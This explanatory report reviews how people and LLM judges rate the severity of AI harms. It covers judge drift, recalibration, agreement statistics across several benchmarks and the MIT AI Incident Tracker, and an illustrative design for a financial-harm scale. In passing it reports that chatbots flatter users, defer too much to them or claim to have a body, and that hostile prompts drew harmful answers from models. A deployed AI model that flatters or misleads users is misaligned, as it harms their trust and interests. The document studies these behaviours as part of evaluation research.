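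The number of essays matters because the difference between two versions varies from essay to essay. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 50/√20, or about 11 points. A shift of 133 points is then about 12 standard errors from zero, while a shift of 19 points is less than two. With 100 essays the standard error falls to 5 points, and 19 points becomes nearly four standard errors. So the team has to decide the smallest shift that would matter before choosing how many items to rescore.

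Monitoring weighted kappa also detects drift, but less well. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change in Sonnet 77% of the time, and it doesn't show whether scores went up or down.

### Recalibration

Once a team knows the shift, it can use human-scored items to correct for it. Sunkavalli compared several corrections on essays that were not used to calculate them. The errors are root-mean-square differences from the human score, averaged over the judges.

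| Correction | Human-scored essays | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Also stretch or shrink the scale | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

The first ten essays gave most of the improvement that subtracting an offset can achieve, and 30 to 100 gave nearly all of it. Matching the whole distribution did worse than simpler methods because it also copied chance features of the 100 essays.

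The remaining error is large because a judge and the human scorers disagree about which essays are better. Some of the error may come from the human scores, since the Portuguese essays came from online practice platforms and each had only one set of scores. Running the judge more times makes its scores more stable but no closer to the human average.

Recalibration works better for comparing groups over time. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for scoring essays, its pupils' scores would have dropped by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing hadn't changed. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays reduced that false decline to 0.1 points on average. The error for a single school would usually still be a few points, and no more than 13 in 95% of cases.

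Halo is harder to monitor because its measured size depends on the analysis. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation left between sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality. The human raters' values ranged from 0 to 0.26 when they were analyzed alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges were included. In that joint analysis, the judges' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 on one set of essays, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. A team checking whether halo has increased since last quarter should analyze both quarters together, or it may mistake a change in the analysis for a change in the raters.

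The audit cost about $460 in model fees for 110,571 calls, so a much smaller check is affordable whenever a judge changes.

All of these results are about essays, not harm. If a harm judge shifted by the same share of its scale as Sonnet did, its ratings on a five-level scale would move by about half a level on average, but nobody has shown that harm judges shift that much. The monitor would also need different items, because essays vary widely in quality, while 20 randomly chosen chatbot answers might all be harmless and show no shift even if the judge had become much more lenient about deaths. A harm team would do better to choose incidents near its cut-off, using expert ratings made without seeing the judge's. Choosing by the old judge's ratings would bring back the selection problem that Donoghue and Sgammato describe.

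### When the raters change their minds

Ratings sometimes change because raters have improved their standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed what they called "criteria drift" in nine practitioners using a tool for building LLM judges. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they also work out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria depended on the specific outputs people had seen, so they couldn't have written a complete rubric in advance.

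Nine people are too few to show how common this drift is, but a team rating harm should expect it. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives users false medical warnings. The annotators rate the first incidents level 1 because the users were only worried for an afternoon. Then they read about three people who stopped taking their medicine after a warning, and they start rating every false warning level 2.

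Whether this is drift or a justified change depends on what the rubric measures. If it measures how much harm happened, a warning that caused one worried afternoon is still a 1, and the annotators have let three memorable incidents influence how they rate other warnings. If it measures how much harm could easily have happened, the three incidents are evidence that the earlier ratings were too low. In that case, the team should add the new rule to the rubric, with its reason and date, and rate the old warnings again. Otherwise the change in standard will look like an increase in harm in that month's records.

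A team can separate rater drift from the effect of a rubric change by rating the same old incidents under both rubrics. Suppose a random sample of 60 incidents averaged 2.3 last year under the old rubric. This year's raters give them an average of 2.5 with the old rubric and 2.9 with the new one. The raters have drifted by 0.2, and the new rubric adds 0.4.

Applying the old rubric is easier with an LLM judge, which can do so without influence from the new one, as long as the team still has access to the same model. People who helped write the new rule can't forget it. The team could ask newcomers to apply the old rubric, but would first need to estimate the newcomers' own offsets.

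The expert ratings in the reference set need the same treatment. If the experts move false warnings from level 1 to level 2 and nobody records the change, a rater who still follows the old rubric correctly will appear to rate harm too low.

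## How well do people and models agree on the severity of AI harms?

Hardly anyone has directly measured how well people and models agree on the severity of AI harms. A direct test would give people and LLM judges the same cases and the same described levels of harm, then compare their ratings level by level. Existing studies each do only part of this. Some asked only people for graded ratings. One gave people and models the same five-point scale, but the scale measured how strongly they agreed with a statement, not how severe a harm was. Another compared a model's five-level ratings with experts' answers to a yes-or-no question. These studies still show where people disagree about harm and how easily a single agreement figure can mislead.

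### Graded ratings by people

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) collects 175 requests that could lead a chatbot to harm disabled people. Some are everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Others invite discrimination, such as a request for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. Four people with experience of disability rated how harmful each request was on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated three narrower aspects as mild, moderate or severe: how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person.

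Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for overall harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the narrower questions, so breaking harm into parts doesn't seem to have improved agreement. Alpha was 0.86 for the question of which disability the request concerned, so the raters apparently understood the requests in much the same way but disagreed about how bad they were. A request hasn't harmed anyone yet, so the raters had to imagine the chatbot's answer and then its legal consequences.

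The four raters' medians ranged from 2 to 4, so one person put at least half of the requests at level 2 or below and another put at least half at level 4 or above. If a company acted on every request rated 4 or above, its choice between these two raters would probably affect which requests it acted on more than anything in the rubric would. Yet all four ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99.

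That combination looks like rater offset, but the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each category average covers 10 to 32 requests and disagreements about single requests largely cancel out. Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that each person gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. This finding is hard to reconcile with four nearly identical rankings, unless the differences were small.

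In a much larger study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 hostile prompts to eight models that accept images and text, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers. Raters used a scale whose levels had written descriptions. For example, level 2 means a minor, negligible impact, and level 3 means noticeable harm that people can manage with some effort. Raters who disagreed were usually one level apart, most often split between level 1 (no harm) and level 2. Almost nobody gave a 1 to an answer that someone else gave a 5.

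A one-level disagreement at the bottom of the scale can change a study's conclusion. Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate, which counts any harmful answer, rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5. Readers can also use their published ratings to move the cut-off up one level.

| Model | Ratings at level 2 or higher | Ratings at level 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
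| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o if level 2 counts as harm and slightly better if it doesn't. Claude's ratings got worse either way, by 8.5 points if level 2 counts and 2.5 if it doesn't. The older models were rated by 17 people and the newer ones apparently by a separate group of 12. If the second group chose level 2 more readily, that could explain part of the rise. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because level 2 ratings became slightly rarer for the Qwen models.

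### The answers affect agreement too

Ford and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each model's answers. Besides exact agreement and alpha, they used Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected coefficient that is less sensitive to skewed ratings.

| Model that wrote the answers | Ratings at level 1 | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
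| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

People agreed much more about Claude Sonnet 4.5 than about Pixtral 12B as measured by AC2, but much less as measured by alpha. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make the raters look better or worse.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same share of ratings at level 1, but their alphas were 0.94 and 0.36. Chance-corrected figures often fall when nearly all ratings are at one level, but that can't fully explain this gap. The difference probably comes from the ratings above level 1. When people rated GPT-4o above level 1, they chose level 3 or higher 79% of the time, compared with 43% for Claude. Outright refusals also accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's ratings and less than 2% of Claude's. So GPT-4o's answers were mostly either refusals or plainly harmful, while many of Claude's were borderline.

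A developer who tracks agreement over time may see alpha fall sharply when a new model replaces plainly harmful answers with borderline ones, even though the raters are as careful as before and the model is safer.

### When people and models share a scale

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, come closest to a direct comparison of human and model ratings. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories and found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together unusually often, such as a high income and being Jewish. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with about eight people rating each one. The 23 models answered the same question three times each.

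The average human rating and the average model rating had a rank correlation of 0.62. Because both ratings are averages, one person and one model would probably agree less well. The models' ratings were 0.11 points lower on average, which might suggest that a small correction would align them with the human ratings.

Adding 0.11 to every model rating wouldn't fix the gap between models and people, because the gap varied with the subject. The models rated associations involving religion, immigration status, age, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful, so the addition would move the gender ratings further from people's. Some companies' models were stricter overall than others, but after Le Jeune and colleagues removed those differences, all the models showed a similar pattern across subjects, so a panel of judges from several companies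 would share the same gaps.

Models also chose the highest rating about a third as often as people did. In the hate speech study, LLMs were likewise less likely to report the most serious content. But the models' average ratings varied more from one association to another than the human averages did, because the models disagreed less with one another. For example, if four people give an association a 5, two give it a 2 and two give it a 1, the human average is 3.25. If every model gives it a 4, the models' average is higher even though none of them chose the top rating.

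These ratings are limited evidence about harm severity because the scale measures agreement. Someone can strongly agree that linking women with office jobs reinforces a harmful stereotype and still think the harm is mild. The models may have given few 5s only because they are reluctant to "strongly agree" with any statement. A scale running from "negligible" to "catastrophic" might give a different result.

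### How 87% agreement can mean very little

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) simulated counseling sessions between chatbots and clients with psychological problems. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each session from 1 to 5, using separate descriptions for 28 kinds of harmful behavior. A rating of 2 or more counted as a safety failure.

Two counseling experts checked the ratings by reading 100 of the dialogues and deciding whether each was harmful. Lee and colleagues left out the cases where an expert was neutral. The judge agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of the remaining dialogues and with the second on 80.0%. When a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts said it was, agreement was 77.9%. Lee and colleagues describe these results as strong alignment, although Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

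The published accuracy figures imply these counts for the first expert:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: harmful | 75 | 7 |
| Expert: not harmful | 5 | 4 |

The model judge agreed with the first expert on 79 of 91 dialogues, fewer than the 82 it would have matched by calling every dialogue harmful. It labeled as harmless only four of the nine dialogues that the first expert considered harmless, and nine of the 23 that the second did. The judge rarely missed harm, but this sample gives little reason to trust it when it reports harm.

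The experts didn't agree with each other very well either. The same figures imply that they disagreed on at least 16 of the 86 dialogues for which both gave a clear answer, so they agreed at most 81% of the time. The judge agreed with each expert about that often, so one could truthfully say that it "agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other".

The test also covers only one of the scale's four boundaries, the one between 1 and 2. If the judge had given a 5 to every dialogue it rated 2, 3 or 4, these figures would be the same. They therefore can't support Lee and colleagues' broader conclusion that the rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions in harm, at least among levels 2 to 5.

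When a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, re-rated the counselors' replies, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on whether they were harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on which chatbot had written them. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences between the chatbots. Those differences could explain why the agreement rate varies, but both models rated the same replies, and for most of the chatbots they agreed little more than half the time, which is the rate expected from two coin flips.

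### Would a yes-or-no question work better?

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported much better agreement without severity levels. Raters judged whether a chatbot's reply did one of nine things, such as flattering the user or claiming to have a body. These behaviors may lead to harm, but the study doesn't measure the harm itself. Six people labeled 90 replies, with two labeling each reply. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the model judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

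The DisaBench raters agreed more when rating requests on five levels (alpha of 0.63) than when labeling chatbot answers as harmful or safe (average kappa of 0.31). Two people labeled each of the 525 answers, and they agreed on 73% of them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the statistics and the material differ, but the raters clearly didn't find the answers easy to judge even with only two options.

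Agreement seems to depend more on what the question asks. In a second study by Huang and colleagues, with 20 replies for each behavior, Claude's kappa with people was 0.95 for invented personal details and 0.42 for deferring too much to the user. A rater can point to the sentence where a chatbot claims to have a body, but judging whether it deferred too much depends on how much deference the rater considers normal.

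People can share a standard that models don't, as happened with flattery. Kappa for flattery was 0.76 between people, but only 0.33 to 0.44 between people and the three model judges that Huang and colleagues tried. Overall agreement in the second study also depended on the judge, with kappa against people of 0.65 for Claude, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Claude may have had an advantage because Huang and colleagues had revised their rubrics until its verdicts matched their own reading.

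The position of the boundary also matters. Suppose two raters score 100 outputs on a five-level scale. Both give 60 of the outputs a 1 and another 20 a 4. On the last 20, one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, and each gives the 2 ten times. We can use these same ratings to answer three different questions.

| Question | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Which of the five levels? (quadratic weights) | 0.93 |
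| Is there any harm? (level 2 or higher) | 0.52 |
| Is the harm at least moderate? (level 3 or higher) | 1.00 |

A yes-or-no question can therefore produce much less agreement than a five-level scale, or much more, depending on where it puts the boundary. Asking whether something is harmful at all may be the worst choice, because Ford and colleagues found the most disagreement at that boundary. Teams that collect severity levels can test several boundaries afterward and choose one that suits the decision, which isn't possible with only yes-or-no answers.

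### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker publishes harm ratings assigned by an LLM pipeline that a company called Arcola AI runs. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that it classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Its *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

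Ten of the categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that had used the same database to define and classify AI harms. They include physical harm, financial loss, privacy and damage to democratic norms. The tracker's developers added measurable criteria for the levels, and later added categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. They don't claim that a level means the same thing in different categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm aren't necessarily equally bad.

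In the original version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), Claude Sonnet first read the reports, summarized the incident and listed the harms. A second call to the model then rated each category using only that structured list. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the news reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The drawback is that the second call can't use anything the first one left out.

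His spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a harm rating one or two levels away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Differences were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those that involve counting.

That 20% refers to incidents, and each incident had ten ratings. If 20 of 100 incidents each had one wrong rating, 2% of the 1,000 ratings would be wrong. But most incidents cause only one or two kinds of harm, and the tracker rates a category "negligible" when nobody reported any harm of that type. If each incident had real harm in two categories and all the errors were there, 10% of those 200 ratings would be wrong. An agreement figure for the tracker is hard to interpret unless it separates categories with reported harm from those without. With 13 categories, a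 model could misjudge both of an incident's real harms, correctly rate the other 11 as negligible, and still be 85% accurate.

The tracker's team now makes the stronger claim on its website that the pipeline agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The team promises an article with the evidence. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the model's classifications with an expert consensus on ten incidents. The team chose one incident from each of seven areas of risk and one more from each of the three most common areas.

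Ten incidents are enough to find faults in a pipeline, which was one of the pilot's aims, but too few to estimate how often the pipeline makes errors. If the model had misjudged two of the ten, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The team presents the pilot as groundwork for a larger validation study, which is needed to support the claim of expert-level agreement.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) already depends on the tracker's ratings, analyzing 44,940 of its severity values. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The trend may well be real, but it depends on how the model separates negligible harm from the next level, a distinction even human raters have trouble making. Reports might also have become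 more detailed, giving the model more harm to find. The website advises readers to treat such trends as indicative and check them further.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Kim, Tanase and Mallon argue that much of the disagreement about harm is legitimate. Their raters agreed least about answers that might express pity (kappa 0.09) or ignore someone's disability (0.18), and most about physical danger and stereotypes. Disabled people disagree about whether pity is harmful, and someone who has put up with it for years may reasonably rate it as more severe. Standards also differ between languages, since "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English.

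When raters disagree, forcing their judgments into a single label can discard the most relevant one. In DisaBench, a fifth person settled the 143 disputes over chatbot answers. That person had experience testing AI models but no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than the raters whose own experience matched the case.

Kim, Tanase and Mallon think vague instructions can't explain the disagreement, because the same rubric produced good agreement on clear cases. But people tend to agree on clear cases even when the rubric is vague, so this isn't conclusive. With only four raters, it is also hard to tell whether someone gives high ratings because of their experience or because they rate everything high.

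Lee and colleagues interpret a similar pattern the opposite way. In one example, a client says that coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counselor says that being excluded is painful and gently suggests that there might be other explanations. Under the rubric, this reply counts as level 2 gaslighting. The two experts agreed least about this kind of case, and Lee and colleagues conclude that even trained clinicians may overlook such harms. But a clinician who calls the reply harmless might have noticed the same details and considered them ordinary therapy.

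One way to tell whether raters disagree because they missed something or because they apply different standards is to show each rater what the others noticed. Raters who missed something can then correct their ratings, while those who still disagree have a different standard. If those standards also vary with experience across dozens of raters, carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

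The usual reply to the objection is that raters don't have to agree to use a shared scale, which gives them a common way to record their disagreements. Suppose two wheelchair users rate an answer 4 and two other people rate it 1. The average is 2.5, the same as for ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3. Anyone who sees only the average will think the raters roughly agreed. If the team keeps the individual ratings and records which raters use wheelchairs, the difference between the two groups is easy to see.

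Teams often remove disagreement between raters before anyone can record it. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately recruited from one country because they expected a global panel to give polarized ratings that would dilute the signal. About 90% of their panel was white. A uniform panel provides a consistent reference, but they acknowledge that it may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. Some of the resulting agreement also comes from the choice of whom to ask. They have released the dataset, so other researchers can have different panels rate the same associations.

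Recording who suffered the harm matters too. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that the MIT tracker's ratings don't specify which groups an incident affected, so users can't check whether the model underrates harm to some groups.

Even with a full record, a company still has to decide what to do about the answer that got two 4s and two 1s. It could act whenever the people most affected give an answer a 4, or only when most raters do. Better agreement statistics can't settle that choice, because it depends on whose judgment should count.

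### What human-level agreement can prove

If a model judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, as Claude nearly did in the first EUDAIMONIA study, that is good evidence that it could replace one of the experts on similar cases without making the ratings much less consistent. This would help a team that could otherwise afford only one human rating per incident, though agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right.

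A model judge can agree with an expert as often as a second expert does and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two experts rate 100 incidents and agree on 90. On the other ten, one rates the harm as negligible and the other rates it as minor. The judge also agrees with the first expert on 90, but the ten it gets wrong are fatal accidents that it rates as moderate. Those mistakes would keep the fatal accidents from reaching the response team.

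Perfect agreement between a person and a model can be a sign that their ratings weren't independent. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people and a model checked whether incidents matched certain questions. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot incidents, which no other pair did. The researchers suspected that this person had seen the model's labels, and did not rely on the result.

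Agreement with people also supports a judge's ranking of chatbots better than its estimate of how often each one breaks the rules. Huang and colleagues had three model judges score the same replies from 26 chatbots, one of them tested in four configurations. The judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96, but differed on how often each one broke the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation rate of 28.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 29.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. If a regulator allowed violations in up to 35% of checks, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with two of the judges and fail with the third.

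## How would one build a harm scale for people and models to share?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about money. It wants people and an LLM judge to rate the harm from wrong advice on the same five-level scale. The company, its incidents, and every number labeled illustrative are invented.

Financial harm is one of the easier kinds to start with because lost money usually leaves a record. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* points out that observable harm is easier to detect and yields more consistent data.

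### What are the raters rating?

The figures in these two incidents are illustrative. In the first, the chatbot recommends a fund that turns out to be a fraud. A retired teacher tries to move her $180,000 pension into it, but her bank blocks the transfer. In the second, the chatbot gives the wrong rule for an overdraft fee, which costs 5,000 users $30 each.

If the form asks only "How serious was the financial harm?", careful raters can reasonably take it to mean different things.

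| What the rater takes the question to mean | Blocked transfer (illustrative level) | Overdraft fee (illustrative level) |
|---|---|---|
| What did the worst-affected person lose? | 1 | 2 |
| What could that person have lost? | 5 | 2 |
| What could that person have lost, allowing for how likely it was? | 3 | 2 |
| What did everyone lose in total? | 1 | 4 |

All four raters know the facts and none is careless. Training would help only if the trainer first chose one of the questions.

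Definitions published by the OECD cover part of this. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call an event an AI incident if it leads to actual harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. Near misses are hazards, so the blocked transfer is a hazard and the overdraft fee is an incident. They also treat risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, which keeps likelihood separate from harm severity. Financial losses count as harm to property, but each country decides when a loss becomes "serious".

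The OECD's reporting form partly undoes the distinction. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a single severity field with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. If a team numbered these 1 to 5, the teacher's near miss would rank below a $30 fee. The form does have a separate, optional field for economic losses and the number of people affected.

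Clinicians have had similar trouble. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* compared family doctors' judgments with the research team's in 335 cases. They agreed on 69.0% (kappa 0.37), and the doctors often reported harm where the team saw only poor care that had not hurt anyone. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 Korean nurses rated nine scenarios on a seven-level scale from near miss to death, with a kappa of 0.21. For a mislabeled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 the top level. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a lack of training, but the scale may be partly at fault, because its "mild harm" level included errors that only required monitoring to confirm that the patient was unharmed.

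Rating harm by total loss causes a different problem. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a scale on which a direct financial loss below $10,000 is negligible and one from $10,000 to $1 million is minor. On this scale, a pensioner losing her last $9,000 is a negligible harm, while 300 customers losing $40 each is a minor one. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. It handles likelihood better, because the experts spread 100 points across the five levels for each risk and so could record a small chance of catastrophe without choosing a level in the middle.

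In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how such gaps affect decisions. They wrote rules for when an AI incident needs an international response, including a trigger at harm level 4, and tested them on ten cases. In one, researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million login tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. In another, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. That case scored level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach 4 in any. The scale had no rule for combining categories, so Gomez and colleagues used their own judgment to rate the harm at 4 to 5 overall, which seems right.

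The chatbot company can avoid most of these problems by recording four things separately:

- the actual harm to the worst-affected person, from 1 to 5
- the harm that could plausibly have followed, on the same five levels
- how likely that harm was
- how many people lost money

The teacher's case then scores 1 for actual harm and 5 for potential harm, with nobody affected. The overdraft fee scores 2, with 5,000 people affected, provided the company records the repeated mistake as one incident instead of 5,000.

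Gomez and colleagues treated the number of people affected as an input to severity. Recording it in a separate field seems safer, because a team can combine the two fields later but can't recover them from a combined rating. Potential harm will probably be the least reliable field, so it is better for deciding which cases to look at than for measuring trends.

### What supports each step

The design steps don't all have the same support.

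| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Define the question | Judgment, with evidence from hospitals that vague questions divide raters |
| Collect and sort cases | Long practice in performance appraisal, with little direct evidence of better accuracy |
| Write boundary rules and examples | Experiments for the examples, judgment for the boundary rules |
| Pilot on shared cases | Statistics, since offsets can't be estimated without overlap |
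| Revise | Judgment about what the scale is for |
| Fix a reference set | Experiments on practice with feedback, and essay-scoring data on how many cases are enough |
| Alter cases to test the judge | Small experiments on LLM judges |
| Choose a cut-off | Arithmetic, once someone has decided what a missed case costs |

No experiment has tested the whole sequence on AI harm, so a team that follows it should still expect surprises in the pilot.

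### Collecting cases and writing the levels

The company collects, say, 200 incidents from complaints, refund claims, chat logs and public databases. It searches hardest for incidents at the middle levels of harm, where people recall fewer examples and agree less. Each incident is then written up to cover the same points: what the chatbot advised, what the user did, what it cost, how much was recovered and what other effects followed. Human and model raters read the same write-ups and may not use outside knowledge.

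People who didn't collect the cases sort them into the five levels. This is a version of the retranslation check from performance appraisal. If they disagree because a fact is missing, the company finds the fact or sets the case aside. If they disagree even with all the facts, the company keeps the case. Appraisal researchers would normally drop such a case as an anchor, but raters will have to apply the rubric to cases like it.

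The first draft gives each level a boundary rule. Raters choose the highest level whose rule is true, and use the sums only when the report doesn't describe the consequences.

| Level | Choose this level if the worst-affected person | Sum to use if nothing else is known (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | lost nothing | $0 |
| 2 Minor | lost money | Under $1,000 |
| 3 Moderate | had to borrow or delay a bill | $1,000 to $9,999 |
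| 4 Serious | went without rent, food or medicine, or lost most of their savings | $10,000 to $99,999 |
| 5 Catastrophic | lost their home, became bankrupt or lost a pension they can't rebuild | $100,000 or more |

Gomez and colleagues criticize existing scales for ignoring how vulnerable the affected people are. Rules that rate harm by its consequences partly solve this. If a hypothetical $900 loss means that someone can't pay the rent, the case is level 4, while the same loss to a wealthier user is level 2. The sums in the last column don't reflect that difference, so raters should record when they relied on them.

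The rules also need to use "all" and "any" carefully. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines low physical harm by several statements that must all be true, such as that the patient needed no more than one further visit. On its separate scale for psychological harm, the low level requires only one such statement to be true. A patient who can't work for eight months but never seeks treatment therefore meets the definition of low psychological harm, because there was no extra treatment, and also of severe psychological harm, because the distress lasted more than six months. A level needs "all of these" if it is defined by what didn't happen, but can use "any of these" if it is defined by what did. The company's instruction to choose the highest true level would also resolve the conflict between this patient's two ratings.

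### A pilot and the revision it forces

Three people and two models rate the same 60 incidents (illustrative), about 12 from each level. The table shows eight of them.

| Incident (all figures illustrative) | Mara | Joe | Lin | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong branch hours, nothing lost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Missed return deadline costs $60 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C. Wrong advice on card fees costs $300 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
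| D. $2,500 goes to the wrong account, and the bank returns it six weeks later | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E. User drops insurance and borrows $6,000 for repairs | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| F. User overpays $15,000 in tax and gets it back five months later | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| G. User loses $40,000, most of her savings, to a fraud | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| H. Family loses its home | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

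Joe and Mara gave the same level to all six incidents in which no money came back. Joe's average is 0.6 higher only because of D and F, where Mara rated the user's final loss and Joe rated the initial loss. Subtracting 0.6 from all of Joe's ratings, as if he were consistently harsher, would introduce errors into six ratings that need no correction. Averaging the raters wouldn't help either, since the average for F is 3.0, a level that no rater chose.

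The draft has no rule on whether returned money counts as a loss, so the company adds one: "Money that has come back counts as level 2. Go higher only for what its absence caused, such as a loan or a missed rent payment." D and F both become 2, a rating none of the five raters had given either. The company could have chosen Mara's reading or Joe's instead. It can't make that choice by experiment, because the choice depends on whether it wants to record months of worry about $15,000 as harm.

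Suppose the raters then try the rule on ten new refund cases, because they would remember D and F. The people and Model X now agree on nine of the ten, but Model Y is still usually a level too high. Model Y was also a level above Mara on B, C, E and G, which didn't involve refunds, so it has a consistent offset. The company can correct that later with reference ratings, or choose another model.

Model X has a different fault. It gave no 5s in the pilot, although the people gave about 12 each. A many-facet Rasch model can describe the problem, but the simplest fix is to add a pair of examples, one on each side of the boundary between 4 and 5, and have a person check the model's 4s until it starts giving 5s. Lin had assumed that the loan in E was ruinously expensive. The report doesn't include the interest rate, so the company adds an instruction not to guess missing facts.

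### The reference set and the first release

The company uses another 100 incidents (an illustrative number) as the reference set. Three experts rate them independently, without seeing any model's ratings, and then discuss their disagreements. The company keeps both the first ratings and the agreed ones.

Experts' ratings from before they discuss a case indicate how far their consensus can be trusted. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker team's ten-incident pilot, the two experts' harm ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.31 before discussion. Several models matched or exceeded that figure when the team compared them with the experts' consensus, but 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison is also uneven, because a consensus contains less individual error than one expert's ratings, so a model can agree with it more easily than the experts agreed with each other.

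The same pilot shows why some cases should be kept only for testing. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning risk levels from the EU's AI Act. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, focusing on errors, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five, Opus matched or beat the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. But the team had developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may partly reflect a prompt fitted to those cases. The team plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents in future.

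The chatbot company therefore divides its 100 cases in advance. It uses 20 to train people and provide examples in the prompt, uses 40 to measure offsets, and holds back 40 for the final test. These numbers are illustrative.

Version 1.0 then consists of the rubric, the prompt, the exact model and its settings, any offset correction and the reference set. The company regularly monitors for drift from this release onward. If a later change would alter a reference rating, the company releases the changed scale as version 2.0 and rates some old incidents under both versions.

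Individual ratings can change as well. NHS England lets staff update a harm grade when new facts arrive and asks them to explain the change. The company should do the same, but to track trends it should compare ratings as they stood at a fixed time after the advice, for example 90 days. Otherwise last month's incidents will look worse than last year's because users haven't yet received their refunds.

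### Changing the text but not the harm

Before using a judge, the company should test whether irrelevant changes affect its ratings. Incident F might arrive as a tidy summary, a rambling email or a web page full of stray line breaks, and the judge should rate it 2 each time.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND for running such tests. The software starts with items that already have a correct rating. A language model rewrites them, another model checks the new versions, and people can accept, edit or reject each one. The software then measures how often the judge gives the correct rating.

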